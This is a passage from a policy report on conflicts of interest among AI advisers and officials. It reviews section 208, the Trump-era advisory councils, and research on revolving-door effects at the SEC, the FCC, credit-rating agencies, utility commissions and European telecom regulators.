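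The Emirati chip deal shows how hard such cases are to judge. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) notes that, a few weeks before the deal, the head of an Emirati state fund had "deposited $2 billion" in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. More precisely, MGX bought its stake in Binance with World Liberty's stablecoin. World Liberty still stood to gain, because the issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars behind it and keep the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million. But the administration also had a policy reason for the deal, to spread American technology before China could spread its own, and the timing alone cannot show which reason mattered.

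Extending section 208 to the president would not cover many of these financial ties. Donald Trump Jr.'s firm has invested in xAI, but because he is an adult, his holdings would not count as his father's.

### Lab executives and investors as advisers

Governments also take advice from people who still run AI companies or invest in them.

| Body | Members from labs, suppliers or investors | Who chose them | Subject |
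| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 to January 2025 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the heads of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia | Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas | AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, members named in 2026 | Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, among others | Trump | Science and technology policy, including AI |
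| Army Reserve's Detachment 201, from June 2025 | Executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, and an adviser to the lab Thinking Machines | US Army | The Army's use of new technology |
| Individual UK advisers, from 2023 | The investors Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford | The governments of Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer | Model testing (Hogarth); a national AI plan (Clifford) |

The Homeland Security board probably had little influence. Its main product was a set of voluntary guidelines, and the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in January 2025. Members of such boards who are there to speak for a company can serve as "representatives" rather than government employees, which exempts them from section 208. The government expects representatives to be partial and relies on everyone knowing whom they speak for.

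The science council is closer to power. According to the Revolving Door Project, 12 of its 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. Members like Zuckerberg can't realistically sell their stakes, since he would have to give up the company he founded. If he recused himself from everything that affects Meta, he would have little to say about AI. For members who serve as special government employees, the remaining option is the looser waiver, which the White House can grant if it decides that its need for the person outweighs the conflict of interest. A council with more independent scientists would need fewer such waivers.

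The four members of Detachment 201 joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels and were expected to serve about 120 hours a year. Under the definitions reprinted in the FLRA's *Conflict of Interest Statues*, reserve officers count as special government employees while on active duty for training, so section 208 applies to them during that time. The four members' companies sell to the military or want to, so the conflict is obvious, but it is easier to contain than the science council's. A contract names the companies involved, so an officer from Palantir can stay out of Palantir's deals and still be useful on other work. It is harder to stop an officer from steering the Army towards the kind of product that Palantir sells.

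Britain has no close equivalent of section 208 for outside advisers and relies mainly on codes of conduct, declarations of interests and terms agreed with each person. Hogarth, who had invested in Anthropic, agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models when he took charge of the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. This was a sensible condition, since he would be overseeing tests of those companies' models. Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The government agreed to take forward all 50 of the plan's recommendations. Advice that broad might not have counted as a particular matter even under American law.

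### An adviser who has sold everything

Suppose an adviser sells all her AI shares before starting work and promises to recuse herself from any matter involving a former employer. She expects to return to venture capital in two years but hasn't discussed this with anyone. In June she recommends dropping a safety rule for AI companies, and in September she calls a venture firm about a job.

She has not broken section 208. The statute covers jobs that an official is negotiating or has arranged, and in June she had done neither. If she had called the firm in May, its financial interests would have counted as hers, and she might have had to stay out of the decision. The same would be true if the firm had promised from the start to take her back. The STOCK Act also requires senior officials to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but again only once they negotiate or agree on a job.

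An official who may return to an AI company could easily have as large an incentive as a shareholder. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of returning, and dropping a rule would raise her future earnings by $500,000, her expected gain is $300,000. A colleague with $3 million of AI shares would gain the same from a 10% rise in their price. The colleague would have to recuse or get a waiver, but she would not have to disclose her plans.

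This is a conflict of interest by the usual definition, because her private gain could depend on an official decision. But that definition would also cover a doctor who advises a health ministry and expects to practise again, along with most other experts on loan from their profession. Recusal could not work, because she would have to withdraw from all of AI policy. Sriram Krishnan was raising a venture fund within six months of leaving the White House, and he would have been in much the same position if he had already hoped to do so while in office.

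Selling the shares was still worthwhile, because it took away her reason to favour one company over another.

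## What research on financial regulators found

Researchers can't observe officials' hopes of a later job, but in finance they can see who eventually moved and how those people did their jobs beforehand, because fines, lawsuits and credit ratings are public. The results often contradict the popular view that the revolving door makes regulators lenient. The studies also disagree with one another, partly because some look at officials who were judging a future employer and others look at everyone who left.

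Moves from government to large companies are fairly common. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that 495 of the 6,430 directors and executives of S&P 500 companies, or 7.7%, had worked in government. Of these, 65 came from the Federal Reserve and 13 from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. Only 128 had stayed in the sector they dealt with in government, so most of these jobs were probably not rewards for leniency.

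### Two hypotheses about future jobs

The leniency hypothesis is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. According to PBS, Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) during the 2008 crisis, found this convincing enough to call for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated.

The skill-signalling hypothesis instead predicts that ambitious officials will enforce the rules harder to show their skill, because companies in trouble with a regulator want to hire people who know the rules and can win cases. This doesn't necessarily benefit the public, since officials might also favour needlessly complex rules so that companies will pay more for someone who understands them.

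A small model in Kempf (2017), in *The Job Rating Game*, shows how the same job offer can push in either direction. It describes an analyst at a credit-rating agency who may later move to an investment bank and who chooses how much effort, e, to put into getting ratings right:

U(e) = w + p(e) × G − C(e)

Here w is the analyst's salary, p(e) is the chance of an offer from the bank, G is the lifetime gain from taking it, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The analyst does best by working harder until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to the expected gain, which is where C′(e) = p′(e) × G. If G is $500,000 and a week of extra checking raises the chance of an offer by one percentage point, that week is worth $5,000 to the analyst.

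Kempf's model assumes that banks reward accuracy. If they reward favours instead, softening a report might raise the chance of an offer by one percentage point, and the same $5,000 would be a reward for leniency. A larger G strengthens the incentive in both cases, but whether it encourages accuracy or leniency depends on what employers look for when they hire.

This can also be tested, because when outside jobs become less valuable, enforcement should weaken where employers reward skill and get tougher where they reward favours.

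### Bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the largest group, using 34,064 career histories from a professional networking site. The histories covered people who had worked for the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, two other federal banking agencies or a state regulator. To measure strictness, they counted the harshest public orders that federal regulators had issued to banks in each state and year, such as withdrawals of deposit insurance and orders to stop unsafe practices.

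Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If they were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at those times. Many more people also joined the regulatory agencies when enforcement was strict, and the estimated link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as the link with departures. Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people join to learn demanding new rules and leave to sell what they have learned.

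The study rules out less than it seems to, because it does not link individual regulators to particular decisions. Some examiners could have traded favours even as total departures rose. Banks under harsh orders also need staff who understand those orders, so they would have reason to hire regulators regardless of their record. The sample also included anyone who had worked for the agencies, even Federal Reserve employees who never supervised a bank. The paper calls this part of the evidence "admittedly naïve".

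Its findings on retention are more solid. The median stay was six years, and people with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than others. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. An agency can lose much of its expertise through such departures even if no one who leaves has favoured a bank.

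### SEC lawyers

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, a study published in final form in 2015, could connect people to decisions. They used court records to identify 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and then traced where each lawyer went. By 2011, 31% had joined private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC.

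The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined law firms obtained larger damages in cases that involved damages, but they did not differ from their colleagues on the other two measures.

A clearer pattern appeared among lawyers who went to firms that regularly defend clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues found that the more of the sample's cases a lawyer's next employer had defended, the tougher the lawyer's enforcement outcomes were, although leniency should be strongest here because these firms have the most to gain from a friendly regulator. Each additional case the firm had defended was associated with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief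 executive.

Able lawyers may both win more and get better job offers, in which case the prospect of a job didn't cause the toughness. The study adjusted for education and experience, but these are crude measures of ability. It also found some sign of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among Washington-based lawyers who left for these specialist firms, and among lawyers whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff.

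The study's larger weakness is that it examines only what happens after the SEC files a case. The easiest way for a regulator to favour a company is not to file one, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated without filing a case. *Dangerous Liaisons*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, makes a similar criticism of an academic study that played down the problem. According to the report, that study covered only "a sliver" of the SEC's work and left out dropped investigations and the relief the agency grants to particular companies.

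A later change in the ethics rules created something close to the test that Kempf's model suggests. For a year after leaving, federal officials above a certain base salary ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their old agency on behalf of a new employer. The SEC was exempt until 2013. When the exemption ended, outside jobs became less valuable to SEC attorneys above the salary threshold but not to those below it. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found that the attorneys above the threshold then increased their enforcement activity. The leniency hypothesis predicts this increase, whereas skill-signalling predicts a decrease.

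The same study used payroll records covering 22 million federal employees to show that officials care about these jobs. At 33 agencies, salaries clustered just below the threshold. An estimated 49% of regulators there each gave up about $6,400 in pay to stay under it.

I would put more weight on this evidence than on comparisons between people who left and people who stayed, because these officials were still in government and did not choose the change that affected them. But attorneys who could no longer leave so easily may have worked harder for promotion inside the SEC. In that case, they would have enforced less before the change because they were spending time on outside prospects, rather than doing anyone favours. The officials who kept their pay below the threshold had also earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, which doesn't suggest they were idle.

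The evidence on agency heads points the other way. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) traced the careers of people who ran 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. (The summary gives the sample as about 500 people in its text and 1,338 under its charts.) Heads who had worked in the private sector both before and after the post enforced more strictly than the others and oversaw more rules, and more complex ones. This supports the skill-signalling hypothesis, which predicts both tougher enforcement and more complex rules. However, this is a correlation, and agencies with heavy enforcement workloads may attract people whom companies want to hire. An agency head's record is also far more visible than a staff attorney's, so being tough may improve a head's job prospects more than a staff attorney's.

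### Why two studies of rating analysts disagree

Credit-rating agencies are private companies, but their work resembles a regulator's. An analyst judges how likely a borrower is to repay, the borrower wants a high rating, and investors and bank regulators rely on the result. Researchers can evaluate ratings more easily than lawsuits because later events show whether a rating was right.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left credit rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company. Suppose two agencies always gave a company the same grade, until an analyst at one of them raised it by a notch shortly before taking a job at the company. If the other agency didn't change its grade, the extra notch was probably a favour.

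Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they switched jobs, and those ratings became less informative. There was no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies, so general optimism or a general loss of interest in the job is unlikely to explain the inflation.

Kempf reached a much more favourable conclusion from a study of 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (bundled loans such as mortgages) issued between 2000 and 2009. In the final version, summarised in Kempf (2019), 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank. Kempf judged accuracy mainly by how much Moody's later had to correct a rating. A separate team made those corrections, so analysts couldn't hide their mistakes. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired, an increase of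 78%.

Kempf tested whether the prospect of a bank job made analysts work harder by looking at times when banks were recruiting more and at analysts whose contemporaries at Moody's had just left for banks. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of being hired improved analysts' accuracy by an estimated 38% to 44%.

The studies' findings differ mainly because they looked at different job moves. Cornaggia and colleagues chose analysts who had rated their next employer. Most of the analysts in Kempf's study who joined a bank had not dealt with it in the previous year, so they had little chance to favour it and could impress it only with good work. Among analysts who had recently rated a bank's deals, Kempf found that optimism about those deals raised the chance of a job there. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts got worse at rating their future employers' securities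 in their last year at Moody's.

Kempf's result is only partly reassuring, because the study compared analysts with others at Moody's who rated similar products at the same time. Even the most accurate analysts could have been far too generous if the whole group was, and ratings of mortgage debt in those years were notoriously bad. The results suggest that the revolving door was not a main cause of those bad ratings, but they don't show that banks wanted tough ratings.

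### What companies get from former regulators

Shareholders seem to approve when a financial company hires a former regulator. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studied such executive hires from 2001 to 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement, or $60 million for a company worth $10 billion. The rise doesn't show whether investors expected the hire to obtain favours or to prevent expensive mistakes, since they would welcome either.

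The changes that followed these hires fit the expertise explanation better. In the quarter after a company hired an executive from an agency that oversaw it, company-specific swings in its share price fell by about 7.5% of their average, and the company reduced its debt relative to its size. Nothing similar happened when the new executive had no regulatory experience or came from an agency that did not oversee the company. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* also reports little evidence of lower fines in the two years before and after a hire.

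The new executives may not have caused the fall in risk. A regulator could have told a company to become safer, and the company could have hired a former regulator as part of its response. The data on fines also leave out non-public actions, so Shive and Forster conclude only that any trading of favours was not flagrant.

Other evidence suggests that companies that use former regulators do get better treatment. The SEC writes to companies when it has questions about their financial filings, and a company whose reply doesn't satisfy it may have to amend them. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) found that companies that used former SEC lawyers to reply had about 32% lower odds of amending their filings than companies that used other lawyers. Their share returns were also 3.9 percentage points higher afterwards. Lawyers who had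 left the SEC recently accounted for the effect, which the study attributes to their familiarity with former colleagues.

That may be right, but knowledge of an agency's current practice also goes out of date. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found a similar pattern across 12,869 firms, which were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left an agency within the past two years. They interpret this as a sign of the appointees' knowledge. The same pattern is therefore used as evidence for contacts in one paper and for expertise in the other, and timing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

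George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) recounts how former staff of the board that inspects American audit firms improperly told their new employer, KPMG, about the board's inspection plans. It also describes research suggesting that former inspectors can improve a firm's audits.

The best-known estimate of what a connection is worth comes from *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Kermani, Kwak and Mitton, 2016). The paper studied the news in November 2008 that Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, would be nominated as treasury secretary. It counted a financial company as connected if, for example, its executives had met Geithner while he was at the New York Fed or had served with him on the board of a non-profit. Connected companies' shares gained about 6% more than expected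 on the first full trading day and about 12% more over ten trading days. When tax problems threatened the nomination in January 2009, those shares lost ground.

The reversal is the most persuasive part of the evidence. The first rise came in the same few days as the government's rescue of Citigroup, which makes it hard to interpret, but the January news had a separate cause and the shares fell. The study measures what investors expected from Geithner, not what he did. His connections were also mostly with large New York institutions, which might have gained from any treasury secretary determined to rescue the biggest banks. Acemoglu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that, in an acute crisis with wide discretion over policy, officials turn for advice to people they already know. This would favour the companies those people run, even without bribes or promises of jobs.

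### Cultural capture at the New York Fed

Kwak, who co-wrote the Geithner study, counts such relationships as a form of cultural capture, alongside shared identity and status. The New York Fed is a natural place to look for such capture. It supervises many of the largest American banks, some of its examiners work in the banks' buildings, and member banks elect most of its directors. In 2009 its board included Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase.

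That year the New York Fed's new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the crisis. Beim interviewed staff and reported that people were afraid to speak up, that the need for broad consensus slowed and weakened decisions, and that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

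Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as one of the specialist examiners hired after the financial crisis, and was assigned to the team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. The Fed dismissed her after seven months, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014. Her team had examined a deal in which Goldman took a fee to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander look better capitalised. A senior supervisor called the deal "legal but shady". The team raised it with Goldman only gently, and afterwards an examiner worried that pressing harder would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future.

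Segarra also said her superiors had pushed her to drop a finding that Goldman had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Goldman said it had a policy, and the New York Fed denied firing her over the finding. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether the examiners had been too soft.

Together these sources make deference at the New York Fed hard to doubt, but they are weaker evidence for Kwak's explanation of it, because explanations that don't involve shared identity or status would also fit. Much of what Beim described was fear of managers inside the Fed, and an examiner who never contradicts the boss may go easy on a bank without admiring bankers. The worry about future disclosures in the Santander case suggests a practical reason to stay polite, since examiners rely on a bank's cooperation to get information. The recordings also cover only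 one team at one bank, and the person who made them was in dispute with her employer.

A recent study of SEC accountants isolates the effect of identity much better. Kubic, Silva and Toynbee obtained the work histories of more than 250 accountants who review companies' financial filings, as they explain in *Conflicted Regulators* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024). Most had come from one of the four largest audit firms, so some were reviewing companies whose accounts their former employer had approved. *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* (McCombs School of Business) reports that new reviewers were less likely to flag errors at those companies. Expertise alone should have made them more likely to do so.

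McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that the bias faded as reviewers spent more years at the SEC. Their old professional identity seems to have weakened over time. But their hope of returning to the audit firm could also have faded, so the pattern does not completely rule out a career motive.

deHaan and colleagues found no such bias among SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms, in a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. The two results can both be right. That test compared everyone from private practice with everyone else, while Kubic and colleagues looked at reviewers who were dealing with the clients of their own former firm.

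Culture may also help explain why SEC lawyers do not go on to represent shareholders who sue companies. Platt (2021) calls this lack of movement between the two jobs the "non-revolving door". Shareholders' lawyers sue over many of the same offences that the SEC pursues, so they could use an SEC lawyer's skills. Yet none of the enforcement lawyers identified as working at the SEC in 2015 left to do traditional shareholder-side work, according to ProMarket, and none of the enforcement division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had done it before. SEC lawyers may identify with the lawyers who defend companies and look down on those who sue them. Pay and opportunity could also explain the pattern, and in any case a preference about where to work is not evidence of lenient enforcement.

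### When ties led to leniency

The clearest cases of leniency involve officials who could favour a specific company that might soon hire them. Rating analysts favoured their future employers shortly before moving to them. Kempf cites a similar finding by Tabakovic and Wollmann that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other firms nearby.

The prospect of leaving was mostly associated with better or tougher work when officials were not judging the company that later hired them, especially if outsiders could see the results. Banks could check how accurate an analyst's past ratings had been, and law firms could read case records. Analysts in Kempf's study were almost four times more likely to join a bank whose products they weren't rating than one whose products they were, so accuracy was usually the better way to get hired.

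The SEC attorneys who became more active after the rule change do not fit this division neatly, since nothing links their earlier restraint to particular employers. Still, their work differs from a published rating because much of it happens before a case exists. When an attorney decides not to pursue a company, people outside the agency have little to check. Leniency could be more common in such decisions than the studies of finished cases suggest, but the records needed to find out are mostly confidential.

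Past employment mattered when it was recent and when the official was reviewing work connected to the old employer. General industry experience had no consistent effect, though among agency heads it was associated with stricter enforcement. The evidence on personal connections such as Geithner's comes from a crisis in which officials had to make very large decisions within days, with few rules to constrain them and little time to consult anyone they did not already know.

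## What research on telecom and utility regulators found

In some ways telecom is a closer match for AI than banking is. A few large companies dominate the industry, the rules are technical, and one specialist agency usually enforces them. A new phone company also depends on the established company's network to carry its calls, much as AI labs rent computing power from companies that sell competing models.

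Much of the American research concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone, cable and internet companies. It has five commissioners, down from seven before 1983, who are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They vote in public, so researchers can compare each commissioner's decisions with that person's career. The FCC has much more power than CAISI, since it can fine companies and stop mergers. Expertise is a worry here too, and GAO, Congress's auditor, has examined whether the FCC has the staff to keep up with technologies such as broadband.

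### Former broadcasters on the FCC

Complaints that the FCC was too close to broadcasters are at least 50 years old. In *A Modest Proposal To Reform the Federal Communications Commission*, Geller (1974) criticized the agency's "overidentification" with the powerful parts of the industries it regulated and proposed single 15-year terms so that commissioners would not need to seek reappointment.

One suspected cause was that some commissioners had worked in broadcasting. In 1979 the political scientist William Gormley tested this by comparing their votes with those of their colleagues. The former broadcasters were more likely to favour the industry in their decisions, as Emery and Faccio note in their review of earlier research. But a commissioner's party predicted votes better than a past job in broadcasting did.

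In 1986, Jeffrey Cohen studied the FCC again, this time looking at how commissioners' votes changed during their time in office. Once again, having worked in the industry made only a modest difference. Commissioners who left for industry jobs tended to side with the industry more often in their last year in office. This fits the leniency hypothesis and resembles how credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join. It could also mean that some commissioners came to agree with the industry and then looked for work there.

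These studies cover many votes but few commissioners. If seven commissioners each vote 100 times, researchers have 700 votes to analyse. But if only two of the seven once worked in broadcasting, the comparison depends on those two, and either might have had unusual views for other reasons. Most FCC decisions are also unanimous, so commissioners differ in only a minority of votes.

The effects of party and career are also hard to separate, because a president who wants light regulation can appoint a broadcaster who already believes in it.

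Party probably matters more now than it did when Gormley was writing. By law, no party can hold more than three of the FCC's five seats, so presidents have to appoint some commissioners from outside their own party. They could once look for outsiders who agreed with them. *Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) found that these appointees have become more likely to share their own party's views, as party and ideology have grown more closely linked.

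Industry may also influence commissioners before any vote, by affecting which subjects they raise. In a 2020 paper summarised by NewsLab, Pawel Popiel examined 7,530 speeches and statements by FCC commissioners from 1994 to 2017. Party and industry background both affected which topics commissioners raised, and Popiel concludes that the revolving door gives the industry some influence over the agenda. That is plausible, but commissioners who have worked in telecom may simply talk more about what they know, and they can raise a subject without taking the industry's side on it.

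### Meredith Attwell Baker and Comcast

In January 2011 the FCC approved the cable company Comcast's takeover of NBCUniversal, and four months later Comcast hired Meredith Attwell Baker, a Republican commissioner who had voted for the deal. She left the FCC on 3 June to become NBCUniversal's senior vice president of government affairs. Comcast said it had not discussed a job with her until after the deal closed, according to Associated Press' *Regulator to join Comcast after OK of NBC deal* (2011). Baker said she had been planning to seek another term when the company approached her.

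The merger passed 4–1, so it would still have passed if Baker had voted against it. Two Democrats, including the chairman, also supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *FCC Commissioner Meredith Attwell Baker defends move to Comcast as backlash grows* (2011). The fourth vote in favour therefore came from the commission's other Republican, which suggests that an ordinary Republican view of mergers was enough to explain Baker's vote.

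Baker had also objected to the FCC's attempts to impose conditions on the Comcast deal, according to an Ars Technica report that Crooks and Liars (2011) reposted. The FCC still imposed an unprecedented list of conditions, so any attempt she made to help Comcast had limited success.

The public record can't show whether she hoped in January for a job at Comcast. Even if Comcast's account is accurate, a commissioner can guess that a company with a large Washington office might want to hire her. The case shows that the rules allowed a regulator to join a company within months of voting on one of its major takeovers.

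The ethics pledge she had signed barred her from contacting FCC officials while Obama was president and from lobbying the executive branch about the merger, according to Advanced Television's *FCC Commissioner (who approved NBC deal) moves to Comcast* (2011). The pledge did not stop her from lobbying Congress. In announcing her hiring, Comcast praised her knowledge of communications policy and her "exceptional relationships in Washington".

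Former commissioners sometimes help a dominant company's challengers. *The FCC's Revolving Door Is Shameless* (Downie, 2011) gives the example of Kenneth Cox, who left the FCC for MCI, then a small phone company, and helped it challenge AT&T's monopoly. A rule that kept Baker out of Comcast for several years could also have kept Cox out of MCI.

### Tom Wheeler and net neutrality

Tom Wheeler had been the top lobbyist for two of the industries he went on to regulate, working for the cable companies' trade association from 1976 to 1984 and the mobile phone companies' from 1992 to 2004. When Barack Obama nominated him to chair the FCC in 2013, companies including AT&T welcomed the choice, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in MacDailyNews' *How former lobbyist Tom Wheeler became the broadband industry's worst nightmare* (2016).

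Two years later Wheeler's FCC adopted strict net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking, slowing or speeding up selected traffic. It did this by reclassifying the providers as "common carriers", the legal category for traditional phone companies, which gave the FCC much more power over them. Both of Wheeler's former trade associations sued. He also sought to fine AT&T $100 million for slowing down customers with unlimited data plans. Comcast gave up its attempt to buy Time Warner Cable, partly because of scrutiny by FCC staff, though Benton Institute's *How a former lobbyist became the broadband industry’s worst nightmare* says Wheeler blocked the deal.

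Wheeler's record is a good reason not to predict a regulator's decisions from a CV. He had left his last lobbying job nine years before he joined the FCC, while the SEC accountants who were lenient with their old firms' clients had mostly joined recently. He also said he had always worked "with the insurgent, not the incumbent". That fairly describes the cable industry in the 1970s, when it was challenging the broadcasters, and the mobile phone industry in the early 1990s.

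But one tough chairman's record can't show that industry ties have no effect on average, and Wheeler had other reasons to be strict. He first favoured a weaker standard and changed course after Obama publicly called for the stronger one, although he insisted that he had decided independently, according to Next TV's *Wheeler*. The law also left him little room for compromise. A federal court had ruled that the FCC could ban practices such as blocking only if it reclassified the providers, as Sullivan explains.

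Not everyone outside the cable industry saw Tom Wheeler as tough on it. Broadcasters complained that he singled them out and favoured his former employers, and the chairman of Univision joked that FCC stood for "Friendly Cable Commission", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC Chairman Tom Wheeler pushing a packed agenda*.

Wheeler's successor, Ajit Pai, also had a background in the industry, having once worked for the phone company Verizon. Pai, a Republican, voted against the net-neutrality rules in 2015 and led their repeal in 2017. Two chairmen with industry ties therefore took opposite positions on the same rules, and each voted with his party. This fits Gormley's result, though two people are a very small sample.

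### Jobs, elections and investment in utilities

State commissions regulate most American electricity and gas companies, and their members also have reason to think about future employers. The closest figure for how often they join the industry comes from insurance, which states regulate too. Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that 38% of state insurance commissioners between 2000 and 2018 joined the industry after their terms, according to Emery and Faccio.

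Many state regulators would rather keep their jobs than move to industry. *Oust the Louse* (Hauge, Jamison and Prieger, 2011) examined this motive by studying utility commissioners who left mid-term or did not win another term. A commissioner who needs the governor's approval or the public's votes may care more about next year's electricity bills than about a possible job at the power company. This can counteract industry influence, but it can also lead a commission to hold prices so low that the company neglects its network.

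A regulator could encourage a utility to invest and later set prices too low for the company to recover the money. Utilities are especially vulnerable to this because they can't take back an investment such as a power line. A company that expects this will invest too little. Salant (1995) used a model of repeated dealings between regulators and managers to show that the revolving door can reduce the problem, because a regulator who may later want a job in the industry has a reason to treat past investments fairly. That regulator might also set prices too high, and the model can't show which happens more often.

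### State ownership and the price of reaching a rival's customers

In much of Europe, governments opened their phone markets to competition while they still owned the main operator. They were supposed to treat newcomers fairly, but they also made money when their own company did well. A government that planned to sell its shares had another reason to protect the company's profits until the sale.

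Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied these effects on interconnect rates, the prices that new companies pay to connect calls to the main operator's customers. At first, these payments could take up to half of a new company's revenue. Regulators had the final say over the rates, and EU law required them to keep rates close to costs. In practice, rates had little relation to costs. Local rates fell by half on average between 1998 and 2003, and no change in costs could explain the drop.

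The study covered the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003, with 101 yearly observations. It scored each regulator's independence from its government by adding up 12 features, each worth up to one point. These included whether the regulator's members had fixed terms, whether parliament had a role in appointing them, whether the regulator had adequate staff and whether it shared its duties with a ministry.

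In the version of the model that Edwards and Waverman prefer, state ownership raises the rate by

2.618 × S − 0.344 × S × I

where S is the state's share of the operator, from 0 to 1, and I is the independence score. The model separately adjusts for the year and for how urban the country is, since networks cost less per customer in cities. With full state ownership and a typical score of 6.5, the increase is 2.618 − (0.344 × 6.5), or about 0.38 eurocents a minute. The average rate in the data was 1.07 eurocents, so this is a large effect.

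The table shows how much more a fully state-owned operator could charge, in eurocents a minute, than a private one under an equally independent regulator. The simple estimate uses the independence scores as they are, while the preferred one is meant to correct for other differences between countries.

| Independence score | Simple estimate | Preferred estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
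| 6.5 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 7.5 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 8.5 | 0.07 | −0.31 |

Under the preferred estimate, having one more safeguard than average almost removes the advantage of state ownership, while it takes about two under the simple estimate. The −0.31 figure should not be taken literally, because it assumes that every extra point has the same effect no matter how independent the regulator already is.

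The preferred estimate may also be biased. To correct for other differences between countries, Edwards and Waverman sorted the observations into three groups by independence and used the groups to predict the independence scores. But the groups are based on those same scores, so they may carry over some of the bias. A more convincing check compared each country only with itself over time, and found that a one-point rise in independence went with a fall of about 0.22 eurocents. But countries that strengthened their regulators may have made other reforms at the same time, and ownership changed too little within most countries for this method to isolate its effect well.

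Johannes Bauer had earlier found higher rates under state ownership but no benefit from independence. He used one year of data from the same 15 countries, which is too little to detect anything but a very large effect.

Formal safeguards are also an imperfect measure of how regulators behave. Britain scored 5.75 on these safeguards, below the average, yet most experts regarded its regulator as the most independent in the EU. Britain's main operator was fully private, and its local rate in 2003 was the lowest of the 15 countries.

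### Independence from governments and from companies

Most of the research on finance is about what individual officials stand to gain. The European phone data add a conflict of interest for the government as a whole. A minister may want phone companies to earn high profits simply to help the state's budget, even if no official owns shares in them or hopes to work for one. Disclosure forms would not reveal this motive, and one official's recusal would not remove it.

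The same data offer less support for independence as a remedy for industry influence. When the main operator was fully private, greater independence from the government had no detectable effect on rates. The index was not designed to measure independence from companies, which can conflict with independence from the government. For example, funding a regulator through industry fees makes it harder for a minister to cut its budget, but also makes the regulator more dependent on the companies it oversees. Commissioners whose fixed terms protect them from dismissal may still be influenced by the jobs they want afterwards.

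A regulator's political independence can still matter when the companies it regulates are private. Edwards and Waverman describe research by Rui de Figueiredo and Edwards on what new phone companies in the 50 American states paid to rent parts of the established companies' networks. Those prices varied with whether regulators were elected or appointed, the ideology of state legislators, and campaign donations from each side of the industry. Companies may donate to politicians who already support them as well as to win new support, so the last result does not prove that donations changed the prices. But it suggests that studies of the revolving door could miss a lot of industry influence, because a company can pressure a regulator through politicians without hiring anyone.

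## Whether industry influence weakens AI rules or shuts out rivals

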